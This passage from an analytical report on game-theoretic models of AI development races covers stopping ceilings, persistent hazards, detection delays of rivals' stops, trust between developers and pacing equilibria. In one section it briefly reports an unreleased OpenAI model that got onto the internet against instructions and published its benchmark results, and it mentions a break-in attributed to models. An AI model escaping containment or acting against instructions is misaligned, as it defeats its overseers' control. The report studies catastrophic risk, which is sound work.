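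### Races without a ceiling

For an exponential hazard, λ′ equals κλ, so the ceiling is where the scaling gain equals κλ/(r + λ). This ratio rises with the hazard but never reaches κ. If the scaling gain stays above κ, the bound does not limit the race, however high the hazard.

Suppose the scaling gain is 0.5 a year regardless of the rival's position, with r = 0.1 and λ0 = 0.02. At κ = 0.4 there is no ceiling, whereas in the baseline the same developers would stop after eight years, when the hazard reached 0.5. Here the race never ends, though a missing ceiling doesn't always mean that. If one developer stopped, the other would always gain by continuing, so stopping first would keep a developer's own profits from growing without ending the danger.

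At κ = 0.8 there is a ceiling:

0.8λ/(0.1 + λ) = 0.5

λ = 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.167

t = ln(0.167/0.02)/0.8 ≈ 2.65 years

The probability of catastrophe up to that point is about 17 percent. But the hazard then stays at 0.167 per year, giving a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in every further 4.2 years. The total probability reaches 76 percent by year 10 and keeps rising toward 100 percent unless something lowers the hazard.

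This race still ends earlier than the baseline race, which lasts four years. With a constant scaling gain g, the hazard at the ceiling is r·g/(κ − g), which is below the baseline's g only if κ exceeds g + r, which is 0.6 in the example. Persistent danger therefore shortens races in which the hazard grows quickly and prolongs those in which it grows slowly. Safety research that cut κ from 0.8 to 0.4 would remove the ceiling.

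Halving the discount rate r to 0.05 halves the hazard at the ceiling and ends the race about ten months sooner, because more patient developers care more about the lasting danger they create.

A constant hazard can't stop a race, since λ′ is zero. The Cournot firms in the previous section, which stopped after 0.59 units of time under a constant hazard of 0.5, would now keep cutting costs forever. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that the growth of risk, not its level, restrains developers here.

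The problem also arises when the hazard grows linearly. If the hazard starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.1 every year, λ′/(r + λ) starts at 0.83 but drops below 0.5 within a year and keeps falling. Fudenberg and Koh's condition fails in this case. A small step forward at the start is a loss, but for a developer with a frozen rival, continuing development forever is worth about 14 years of current profit, while stopping immediately is worth only about 8.

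If the danger persists after development stops, catastrophe is eventually certain whether developers race, stop or never start. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the assumption that stagnation is safe. A race can still be compared with the alternatives by the risk of catastrophe by a given date. Suppose that a rival's progress reduces a developer's profit by 0.25 a year, so two developers advancing together gain only 0.25. At κ = 0.4, a coordinated pair would stop after 5.3 years at a hazard of 0.167, while racing developers would never stop. The risk of catastrophe within ten years is 18 percent without any development, 68 percent with the coordinated stop and 93 percent with the race.

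### Nothing left to lose

In the baseline, a higher hazard at every level of capability can only make the ceiling come earlier. When the danger persists after development stops, the effect depends on how the hazard rises. The table starts from the race with κ = 0.8.

| Change to the hazard | Years until the ceiling | Hazard at the ceiling (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.17 |
| λ0 doubled | 1.8 | 0.17 |
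| Constant of 0.1 added | 3.5 | 0.43 |

Adding a constant c to the hazard raises its level without changing its growth, λ′, so the restraint becomes λ′/(r + c + λ). This is the same as raising the discount rate r by c. The developers expect to lose their future profits sooner, so they lose less by adding to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

Doubling λ0 doubles both the hazard rate λ and its growth λ′. The restraint becomes 2λ′/(r + 2λ), which equals λ′/(r/2 + λ). Doubling λ0 therefore has the same effect as halving the discount rate r, so the developers stop earlier.

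A constant hazard could represent danger from outside the race, such as nuclear war, if that danger would also end the developers' profits. Reducing it would then make the world safer directly and also give the developers more to protect. A safety measure that halves λ0 is less useful in this model, because it lets the race run for another ten months and leaves the world with the same permanent hazard.

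Environmental economists faced the same problem earlier. Clarke and Reed found that the risk of a catastrophe can speed up extraction, because people want the benefits before it happens. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, add the hazard of an abrupt climate disaster to society's discount rate. A higher discount rate by itself weakens the case for early action because it makes the future count for less, but a planner can lower this hazard because it depends on the stock of greenhouse gases. In their model of a growing economy, the planner ends emissions at a finite date, and the hazard fades as the gases decay.

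Without regulation, Tsur and Zemel's economy goes to the opposite extreme. Each household takes the hazard as given, treating λ′ as zero, so emissions rise to the highest economical rate. Two AI developers fall in between, because each knows that its own advance can raise the hazard but ignores what its rival would lose.

### When every active developer adds danger

The baseline also assumes that a second developer at the frontier creates no extra danger. In another extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise with the number of developers still scaling. The danger again ends when all have stopped. The ceiling is now the point where the gain from scaling for level developers falls to the hazard one developer would create alone.

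The lone hazard matters because it is the only hazard the last active developer faces. That developer may continue until its scaling gain falls to the lone hazard, even if everyone else has left. It then stops, and a developer that leaves just beforehand can count on its stopping. The higher hazard that several developers create together can't make the bound earlier, because part of that hazard disappears when one of them leaves.

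Suppose each of two developers adds a hazard of 0.02·e^(0.8t) a year, and the scaling gain is again 0.5. Each developer's own hazard reaches 0.5 after four years, when the total is 1.0. Both continue until then because each compares its gain only with the hazard it adds itself. The probability of catastrophe is 70 percent, compared with 45 percent if only one had raced. If they had stopped when the total reached 0.5, the race would have ended after 3.2 years with a risk of 44 percent. With five developers, the limit is still four years, but the risk rises to 95 percent.

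Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that one developer's exit may embolden the rest. In this example, the total hazard after three and a half years is about 0.66. If one developer stops then, the other faces a hazard of only 0.33 and continues for another half a year. The other developer would have stopped at once if the hazard had stayed at 0.66. Fudenberg and Koh have not proved that this makes developers more reluctant to stop first, but the lower hazard does reduce the pressure to stop on those that remain. If the stopped developer's systems stayed dangerous, the hazard wouldn't fall in this way. Their danger would act like the added constant, and the remaining developer would have less to lose.

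Whether hazards add up across AI developers depends on why systems fail. If any system becomes uncontrollable at the same unknown level of capability, the second developer to reach a given level adds no danger, because the first has already shown whether that level is safe. If failures depend on how each company trains and guards its systems, every developer adds its own risk of disaster. The evidence so far seems closer to the second case, since attack rates in UK AISI's tests fell over successive Anthropic models but rose over successive OpenAI models.

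### How much of the danger from AI would remain

The baseline's assumption that finished systems are safe fits AI poorly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents in which existing OpenAI models caused trouble before any public release. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, an unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and published its benchmark results. Halting the training of better models would not have made these two harmless. But OpenAI withdrew the second model, so a developer can end some of the danger by switching a system off.

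Stopping development can't remove the danger once others have copies of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That is enough against ordinary attackers but not against the most capable states. Thieves could also run a stolen model without its safeguards. Other developers publish their weights deliberately, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove the safety constraints and run these models on their own hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot said its most powerful open-weight model trailed the best closed ones, so the models that can't be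 recalled may be somewhat less dangerous than the most advanced ones.

A more realistic model would therefore let only a share f of the hazard remain. Repeating the derivation with π/(r + fλ) as the value of a stopped business gives the stopping rule

scaling gain = (1 − f)·λ + f·λ′/(r + f·λ)

The first term is the danger that stopping removes, and the second reflects the growth of the danger that remains. With f = 0 this is the baseline rule, and with f = 1 it is Fudenberg and Koh's rule for persistent danger. The table again uses κ = 0.4, where the race has no ceiling if f = 1.

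| Share of the hazard that remains | Years until the stop | Hazard before the stop | Hazard afterwards | Catastrophe probability by the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 70% |
| Half | 7.8 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 90 percent | 10.5 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 96% |
| All | Never | – | – | Certain eventually |

The race is therefore endless only in the limiting case where stopping removes none of the hazard. If stopping removes even a tenth of an exponentially growing hazard, the developers eventually stop, though far too late to be reassuring. In his calibrated scenario, Gan splits the hazard evenly between state and step hazard, which corresponds to the second row at the moment of a stop. That split is an assumption, and nobody has measured f.

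The remaining hazard may also fall over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that systems above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause only until safety catches up. If development stops at hazard λ and safety knowledge keeps growing at Gan's σ of about 1.03 a year, the cumulative hazard from then on is at most λ/σ, so catastrophe is no longer certain. If the developers at κ = 0.8 still stopped at a hazard of 0.167, the chance of a later catastrophe would be about 15 percent.

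But they wouldn't stop there, because a given level of danger does them less harm if it will later fall. Solving their stopping rule numerically shows that they stop at about 3.4 years, when the hazard is 0.31. The total risk, including the years after they stop, is 49 percent. A ceiling is also more likely to exist when the danger falls after stopping. The scaling gain has to be below κ + σ rather than below κ, because stopping replaces a hazard that grows at κ with one that shrinks at σ.

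For systems that developers still control, the best default assumption is probably that danger declines after a stop, provided developers keep funding safety research when they no longer have new models to sell. That assumption is harder to defend for stolen or published weights, because new alignment methods don't reach copies that strangers run. Better defences could still reduce the harm those copies do. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter cited by CBS News that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. A modeller could give controlled systems a falling hazard rate and uncontrolled copies a constant one, but the constant rate would still make catastrophe certain eventually.

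## When rivals cannot see or trust each other's stops

The stopping ceiling holds only if each developer sees immediately when its rival stops and is sure that the rival would respond rationally to its own stop. Later in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh relax these two assumptions in turn. They return to the baseline in which stops are final and the danger ends once both developers have stopped.

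News of a stop now arrives at the detection rate, ω. If a developer has stopped and its rival does not know yet, the chance that the rival finds out in the next short time dt is ω·dt. The average detection delay is 1/ω, so a rate of 2 a year means an average delay of six months. The news is always true, but it does not include when the developer stopped. A developer that has heard nothing does not know whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

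### What the first to stop suffers

In the paper's worked example, a developer at capability x with a rival at y earns a profit of e^(αx − βy). Unlike in earlier formulas, α here is the scaling gain and β is the rate at which a rival's progress cuts a developer's profit. The hazard rate λ is constant and higher than α, so the ceiling is at zero. If stops were immediately visible, both developers would stop right away. Fudenberg and Koh suggest reading the example as the continuation of a race that has already reached its ceiling.

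They use r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which this report treats as rates per year. These values do not meet their stated condition r > α − β, but the formulas below only require r + λ > α − β.

It is easiest to measure every payoff in years of current profit. If both developers stop now, each keeps its profit forever, which is worth 1/r, or 10 years. If both race forever, each one's profit grows at α − β, while discounting and the hazard shrink its value at r + λ:

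value of racing forever = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(r + λ)s) · e^((α − β)s) ds = 1/(r + λ − α + β)

With these numbers that is 1/0.85, or about 1.18 years of profit. Both developers would therefore much rather stop together than race.

A developer that stops first loses profit at 25 percent a year, and the hazard continues, until its rival finds out. The rival then stops immediately because its gain from scaling is smaller than the hazard. This ends the danger, but the first developer never recovers the profit it lost.

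To value this, consider the moment s years after the stop. The news has not arrived yet with probability e^(−ωs), the world has survived with probability e^(−λs), and profit has shrunk to e^(−βs). The developer earns that profit, and at rate ω it also receives the news that makes the profit safe forever, which is worth 1/r times as much. So

value of stopping first = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(r + λ + β + ω)s) · (1 + ω/r) ds = (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

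| Average detection delay | Chance that catastrophe comes before the news | Value of stopping first (years of profit) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| One month | 8% | 9.1 |
| One year | 50% | 4.7 |
| Two years | 67% | 3.2 |
| 15 years | 94% | 1.18 |
| News never arrives | 100% | 0.74 |

### The cutoff for racing forever

Stopping first is worth as much as racing forever when the two formulas are equal. Multiplying out the denominators gives

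(r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(r + λ + β + ω)

Most of the terms appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

ω(λ − α + β) = rα

ω = rα/(λ − α + β)

In the example, the cutoff is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15 a year. If news of a stop arrives at a lower rate than that, racing until catastrophe is an equilibrium. Each developer expects the other to continue until hearing of a stop, and neither gains by stopping first. With instant detection, racing until catastrophe could never be an equilibrium at or above the ceiling.

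The cutoff is low. Racing forever is worth so little that a developer would rather stop first, even if its rival took ten years on average to notice and a catastrophe would probably end the world in the first of those years. At the cutoff, news of the stop has only a one in sixteen chance of reaching the rival before a catastrophe, but the prospect of ten years' worth of profit is just enough to justify the gamble. In this example, then, detection delay alone would have to be extreme to sustain an endless race between developers who are sure of each other's rationality.

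The discount rate r, which dropped out of the baseline stopping rule, matters here because a developer that stops first loses ground now in exchange for safety later. Halving r halves the cutoff, so patient developers can tolerate slower news of a stop. A higher scaling gain raises the cutoff because only a developer that is still racing receives this gain.

A higher hazard or a larger loss β from the rival's progress lowers the cutoff. Both make stopping first more painful, but a developer in an endless race suffers them for longer than one waiting for its rival to notice that it has stopped. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 raises the cutoff to 1/7, which shortens the longest tolerable delay from 15 years to seven.

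### Why fast news limits the overshoot

Above the cutoff, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium of this example, but each developer would still rather stop second. A developer that waits until it hears that its rival has stopped keeps its market position, while the one that stopped first loses some of its own. Past the ceiling, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer until one gives in.

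Faster news of a rival's stop shortens this contest because it makes winning less valuable. Fudenberg and Koh show that outlasting the rival is worth about (α + β)/(rω) more than stopping first, measured in years of profit. With an average delay of a month, this is roughly 0.6 years. Each developer loses (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 years of profit, for every year that both keep racing. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the length of joint delay that would cancel the gain from outlasting the rival, which is 1/ω with these numbers. So if news takes a month on average, the developers can hold out for roughly a month before one stops, and the other takes another month on average to hear and stop.

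The general theorem covers other profit functions and every equilibrium. It uses two bounds that apply at all points past the ceiling. Let b be the smallest rate at which the progress of a rival that is level cuts a developer's profit, and let B be the largest value of the hazard rate plus the loss rate of a developer that has stopped. A developer that stops at once is sure to get all but a fraction B/ω of the value of a joint stop. Continuing together burns value at a rate that b keeps above zero. A developer will not hold out for long in the hope of recovering a fraction that small, so the expected delay before the first stop is of order 1/ω. Adding the time the news takes to arrive gives

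expected overshoot ≤ 1/ω + eB/(b(ω − m)), where m = eB(r + B)/b

The bound applies only if ω exceeds m. In the example, b is 0.25 and B is 1.25, so m is about 18 a year and the average delay must be below 20 days. With weekly news, the theorem limits the expected overshoot to about five months, which allows a catastrophe probability of up to 35 percent at this hazard rate. With daily news, the limits are 15 days and 4 percent. The true overshoot may be much shorter, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem's main result is that the overshoot shrinks to zero as detection becomes instant, so the baseline ceiling is a reasonable approximation when news is very fast.

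The proof also requires B to be finite, so the hazard must be bounded. An exponential hazard that grows without limit breaks this condition, so the theorem does not cover the hazard that *Racing to Ruin* uses in its other examples. The example here avoids the problem by holding the hazard constant. A modeller could instead let the hazard level off, but a high plateau would make m very large and so weaken the guarantee.

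If the hazard grows exponentially without end, racing forever is also no longer an equilibrium, because the cutoff falls as the hazard rises and stopping first eventually becomes worthwhile at any detection rate. With the same r, α and β, stopping first already beats racing forever at the ceiling, where the hazard is 0.5 a year, if the average delay is less than five years. But if detection is slow, catastrophe can come first. With an average delay of a century and κ = 0.4, stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the hazard has passed 4 a year, and the chance of surviving from the ceiling to that point is less than one in five thousand.

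### A rival that might never stop

So far, each developer has known that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each developer is rational with probability p and otherwise is a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They take the device from Kreps and Wilson's 1982 model of predatory competition. Neither developer can observe the other's type. The odds that a rival is rational, p/(1 − p), are convenient to work with. They are 1 when the two types are equally likely and 0.09 when p is about 8 percent.

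If its rival never stops, a developer gets 0.74 years of profit by stopping and 1.18 by racing, a difference of 0.44 years. Whether stopping is worth the risk of losing that much depends on how the developers try to stop.

One of them can stop first and hope that the other follows. If the rival is rational, this gains the value of stopping first minus the value of racing. Stopping first is worthwhile when

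odds × (value of stopping first − 1.18) ≥ 0.44

Even with instant news, the gain is only 10 − 1.18 = 8.82, so the odds must be at least 0.049, a probability of about 4.7 percent. Below that, no amount of monitoring helps, and every equilibrium ends in catastrophe.

Alternatively, both can stop on a date they both expect. Here the temptation is to keep racing past the date until news confirms that the rival really has stopped. If the rival is rational and did stop, the wait is worth

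value of waiting for confirmation = (r + ω)/(r(r + λ − α + ω))

This is less than 10, because the waiting developer keeps the hazard alive by itself. If the rival never stops, waiting saves the 0.44 years. Stopping on the date is therefore worthwhile when

odds × (10 − value of waiting for confirmation) ≥ 0.44

With an average detection delay of two years, the two conditions give the following zones of trust.

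| Zone | Odds that a rival is rational | Probability | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Below 0.096 | Below 8.7% | In every equilibrium, nobody ever stops |
| Medium trust | 0.096 to 0.211 | 8.7% to 17.4% | In some equilibria, rational developers stop together at once, and in others nobody ever stops |
| High trust | Above 0.211 | Above 17.4% | An endless race is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and in some, rational developers stop together at once |

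In the low zone, a rational developer that has heard nothing doesn't know whether its rival will never stop, is rational and still racing, or has already stopped without the news having arrived. Fudenberg and Koh show that, averaged over all three possibilities, waiting for news is always better than stopping now. Since both developers reason this way, neither stops and no news ever arrives. They also learn nothing about each other, because rational and never-stopping developers behave identically.

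In the medium zone, a rational developer will stop on a given date if it expects a rational rival to do the same, but it will not stop first. An agreement could help even without enforcement, because it would give each side a date on which to expect the other to stop.

In the high zone, stopping first is worthwhile if a rational rival would otherwise be likely enough to hold out forever. Let L be the odds needed to justify stopping first, R the odds that a rival is rational, and h the probability that a rational rival holds out forever. If R × h exceeds L, the other developer is sure to stop eventually. So either one developer stops for certain, or each holds out forever with a probability of at most L/R. The chance that two rational developers race forever is therefore at most (L/R)². At even odds of rationality and an average delay of six months, L is 0.086 and this chance is at most 0.7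 percent.

### Why better monitoring can hurt

Faster news of a rival's stop makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more attractive to wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped, which undermines a joint stop. A developer that expects to hear within days whether its rival has stopped loses little by racing for those days, and it avoids being the only one to stop. If both developers reason this way, neither stops.

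Suppose the odds are 0.09. At ω = 0.43, waiting for confirmation costs 4.85 years of profit if the rival is rational, and 0.09 × 4.85 is about 0.44. If news arrives any faster, waiting is the better choice and joint stopping breaks down. Going first is worthwhile only once ω reaches 1.79.

| Detection rate at odds of 0.09 | Average delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | More than 2.3 years | Joint stopping and endless racing are both equilibria |
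| 0.43 to 1.79 | Between 2.3 years and 6.7 months | Every equilibrium ends in catastrophe |
| Above 1.79 | Less than 6.7 months | Stopping first is worthwhile, and endless racing is no longer certain |

A monitoring programme that cut the average delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only safe equilibrium, while one that cut it to three months would help. There is also a limit to how much slower news can help. Once ω is below β, which is 0.25 here, the tempting deviation is a short delay rather than an indefinite wait, and joint stopping requires odds of at least 0.074 however slow the news is.

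In this example, better monitoring can make catastrophe certain only in a narrow range, when the odds that a rival is rational are between 0.074 and 0.132 (a probability of 7 to 12 percent). Below that range, joint stopping is impossible at any detection rate, so faster detection can only help. Above it, going first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping fails.

But the form of an agreement may still need to match the speed of monitoring. At even odds, a joint stop on a fixed date fails once the average monitoring delay is below about 34 days, because both developers would prefer to wait and check. At delays that short, having one developer stop first works well. Fudenberg and Koh find that, with instant news and some doubt about the rival, only equilibria with a leader and a follower entirely remove the risk between rational developers. A treaty should perhaps specify who stops first if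 verification is excellent, and a common date if it is poor.

### What holds in every equilibrium

The results about delay differ in strength from those about distrust. When both developers are known to be rational, delayed news of a rival's stop makes an endless race possible but not inevitable. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that the endless race is the worst equilibrium, and that there are still others in which both stop in finite time. A claim that AI companies will race to catastrophe because they can't monitor each other therefore needs a further reason to expect the worst equilibrium. Inertia might be one, since the developers are already racing.

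Low trust has the stronger effect, because every equilibrium there ends in catastrophe, whatever the developers expect of each other. The limits on overshoot under fast news and on endless racing under high trust also hold in every equilibrium. Stopping together is only one of several possible outcomes under high trust, so high trust guarantees that rational developers are unlikely to race forever but doesn't guarantee that they will stop promptly.

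All the results about trust assume a constant hazard and simple exponential profits, and the thresholds depend strongly on the numbers chosen. If the hazard were 0.55 a year, only just above the scaling gain, going first with instant news would require at least a 16 percent chance that the rival is rational, up from 4.7 percent. Joint stopping would require at least 53 percent, even with slow news. Little trust is needed at a hazard of 1 because racing is close to hopeless there, so 0.049 is not a reliable guide to how much trust real developers need.

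The zones are also a poor guide to the total risk. At odds of 0.09, the chance that both developers are rational is only 0.7 percent. Even if every rational pair stopped at once, catastrophe would still follow in more than 99 percent of cases, because one developer who never stops is enough to cause it. Losing the joint stop at ω = 0.43 therefore adds at most 0.7 percentage points to the risk. At even odds, rational developers can coordinate quite well, but there is a 75 percent chance that at least one developer never stops. If the odds are accurate, most of the danger in this model comes from developers who never stop, and relatively little from the effect of doubt on those who would.

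Doubt is much more dangerous when it is mistaken. Suppose both developers are rational, but each believes there is only a 4 percent chance that the other is. Both then race until catastrophe, although they would have stopped immediately if they had known the truth and seen each other's stops. Building trust has the most value in this case, which the model covers if the odds are read as beliefs instead of true frequencies.

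### Who would never stop

When the hazard is high, the type that never stops includes, for practical purposes, any developer that would not stop soon enough, not just fanatics. At a hazard of 1 a year, a rival that stops three years late causes a catastrophe 95 percent of the time.

An honest difference of opinion could produce such a developer. In the survey of concerned and sceptical forecasters, the two groups' estimates implied risk levels that differed by a factor of about 190. With κ at 0.4, and profits that depend on capability as in this example, a developer with the sceptical view would stop about 13 years after one with the concerned view. If the concerned view were right, almost nobody would survive those 13 years. The sceptical developer would not be rational in the model's terms, but it may be sincere and responsive to evidence. Trust here depends less on character than on whether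 both sides see the same danger, so shared evidence about the hazard might build more trust than promises would.

States could fit the type for another reason. In the example, a developer that falls behind still makes some profit, while a catastrophe leaves it with nothing. A government that saw defeat by a rival as equivalent to destruction might continue even after learning that the rival had stopped, to secure a permanent lead. Amodei made a similar distinction at Davos between rival companies and geopolitical adversaries.

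Refusing to go first, however, is poor evidence that a developer would never stop, because rational developers in the low and medium zones also refuse. Public support for a pause is weak evidence that a developer would stop, because one that never would still benefits if its rival does, and so has reason to sound cooperative. Better evidence would be a step that goes against the interests of a developer that would never stop, such as giving inspectors access to its training runs or accepting a legal limit that takes effect automatically when a rival stops.

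The fixed types are probably the least realistic part of the model. Governments change, boards replace chief executives, and a serious accident short of catastrophe could persuade a sceptic, so a developer that would not stop this year might stop next year. If the hazard is low enough to leave time for such changes, the claim that every equilibrium ends in catastrophe is too strong. The assumption that news is always true, on the other hand, makes the model too optimistic. A company could announce a stop and keep training models that outsiders never see, so a rival would have to doubt the news as well as the developer. False reports would make it riskier to follow another developer's stop, and would probably raise the level of trust needed for either kind of stop.

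## When developers can slow down and speed up again

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei went further than he had at Davos and called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him.

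Employees of these companies had made a similar appeal in July, in a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The main obstacle, according to the signatories, is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

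Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when rivals would actually press on. In its model, developers can slow down, pause and speed up again at any time, whereas stops in *Racing to Ruin* were final. A developer that slows down can therefore speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

### A moving safety threshold

Each of two developers chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability rises at that speed. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, also between zero and one, so it rises more slowly than the capability of a developer at full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on the gap between the two and never falls as the gap widens. Because this is a state hazard, the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

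A developer at capability x with a rival at y again earns a profit of e^(αx − βy), where α is greater than β. Each developer can see the other's capability. The discount rate r exceeds α − β, so when both race, profits never grow faster than developers discount them. This excludes an industry with booming profits.

Racing means going at full speed forever. The gap then widens at the rate 1 − g and the danger never ends, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. The contrast is this stark partly because g doesn't depend on what the developers do. By Amodei's own argument, it might, since he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, while current ones can teach them a lot.

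### Effective hazard and the two cutoffs

Suppose the developers are level and exactly at the threshold, and measure every payoff relative to current profit. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without any hazard, so

value of pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they lose everything in a catastrophe:

value of racing = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)) dt

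Here Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard of a race that starts at the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give this race the same value:

value of racing = 1/(r − α + β + effective hazard)

It is an average of the hazard rates along the race, with more weight on early dates. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − α + β + effective hazard

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

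This is the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff comes from a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. While the leader paces, its own capability rises at g and its rival's at 1, so its profit grows at gα − β. If it could do this forever without the rival catching up, pacing would be worth 1/(r + β − gα). Racing is worth at least as much when

r − α + β + effective hazard ≤ r + β − gα

effective hazard ≤ (1 − g)α

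The two cutoffs measure how much profit growth a developer loses by slowing down. A developer that slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, it regains (1 − g)β because the rival takes fewer of its customers.

Fudenberg and Koh prove what happens on each side of the cutoffs in equilibria where each developer's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

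| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Always racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

### What a developer gets by slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, both rates per unit of time. If a developer's discount rate is 10 percent a year, the unit is 30 years and the effective hazard is 3 percent a year. Pacing together is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and racing together is worth 1/2.9 = 0.3448, so both developers would rather pace together.

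Now suppose that one of them is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and that its rival always races. If the leader paces, the rival gains on it at a rate of 0.5 and draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader then resumes racing. Its profits during the safe interval have a net discount rate of r + β − gα = 3, so

value of slowing alone = (1 − e^(−3 × 0.2))/3 + e^(−3 × 0.2) × 0.3448

value of slowing alone = 0.1504 + 0.1892 = 0.3396

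Racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader doesn't slow down. If the rival would pace after catching up, the last factor would be 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the same slowdown would be worth 0.370. The objection that rivals would press on therefore holds in only one of the two equilibria, even though the technology, profits and danger are the same in both.

The pacing equilibrium requires the leader to give up its lead, which may be too valuable to give up if it is large. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the formulas imply that a leader at the threshold waits only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead it races forever, even though its rival would have paced after catching up. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold waits however large its lead is. Having to give up the lead makes pacing harder to apply between countries, since Amodei insists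 that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In this equilibrium the follower draws level with the leader but never overtakes it.

Pacing also depends on where the developers start. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold. Two equally capable developers that start 0.3 above the threshold would pause for 0.6 units of time, with a 44 percent chance of catastrophe before safety caught up. If they started more than about 0.65 above it, they would race forever even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting would take too long and be too dangerous.

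### Why low danger makes racing inescapable

Below the lower cutoff, both developers do better racing together than pacing together. If one planned to pace, the other could race and get at least the value of a joint race, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. No equilibrium can therefore keep both on the threshold forever. Two level developers choosing one common speed would also race, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Competition adds no risk relative to that coordinated choice, and people outside the industry who wanted to slow it down would need a way other than getting the developers to coordinate.

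Low danger per unit of time still adds up to high danger over time. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.4 gives a 33 percent probability of catastrophe after one unit of time and 86 percent after five. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead it loses. There is therefore no equilibrium in which both always race. The developer must be ahead for pacing to help in this way, because if it slows down from a tie, its rival sets the frontier and the hazard doesn't fall.

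Some safety work can therefore backfire. Lowering a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 would remove the risk-free pacing equilibrium and leave a race that ends in catastrophe. Making the threshold rise faster has the opposite effect. At g = 0.6 the lower cutoff is 0.4, so developers could again pace at that hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises linearly with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1, because faster safety progress reduces what developers lose by slowing down but also makes the race less dangerous.

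For low danger to force racing in every equilibrium where developers can base their decisions on history, Fudenberg and Koh need r plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. At a hazard of 0.4, r would have to be above 4.6 instead of 3. Developers that discount less might gain by letting one of them build up a lead. In part of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which developers take turns advancing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing safely, so cooperation between developers can be riskier than pacing.

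### If the hazard is exponential

The main theorem assumes the hazard is concave in the gap, meaning that each step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the previous one. With an exponential hazard, each step adds more than the previous one, so the three regimes are not proved for that case.

Two parts of the argument hold without concavity. Permanent pacing is still impossible when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, because a developer can always secure the value of racing. Always racing still fails above the upper cutoff, because a leader at the threshold gains by pacing briefly. A third result covers more general profit functions and any increasing hazard that never exceeds (1 − g)α. This includes an exponential hazard that levels off below that limit, but not one that keeps growing, since it eventually exceeds the limit. Under this result, permanent pacing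 is possible exactly when both developers value it at least as much as racing at every capability they will pass through. They sustain it by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing.

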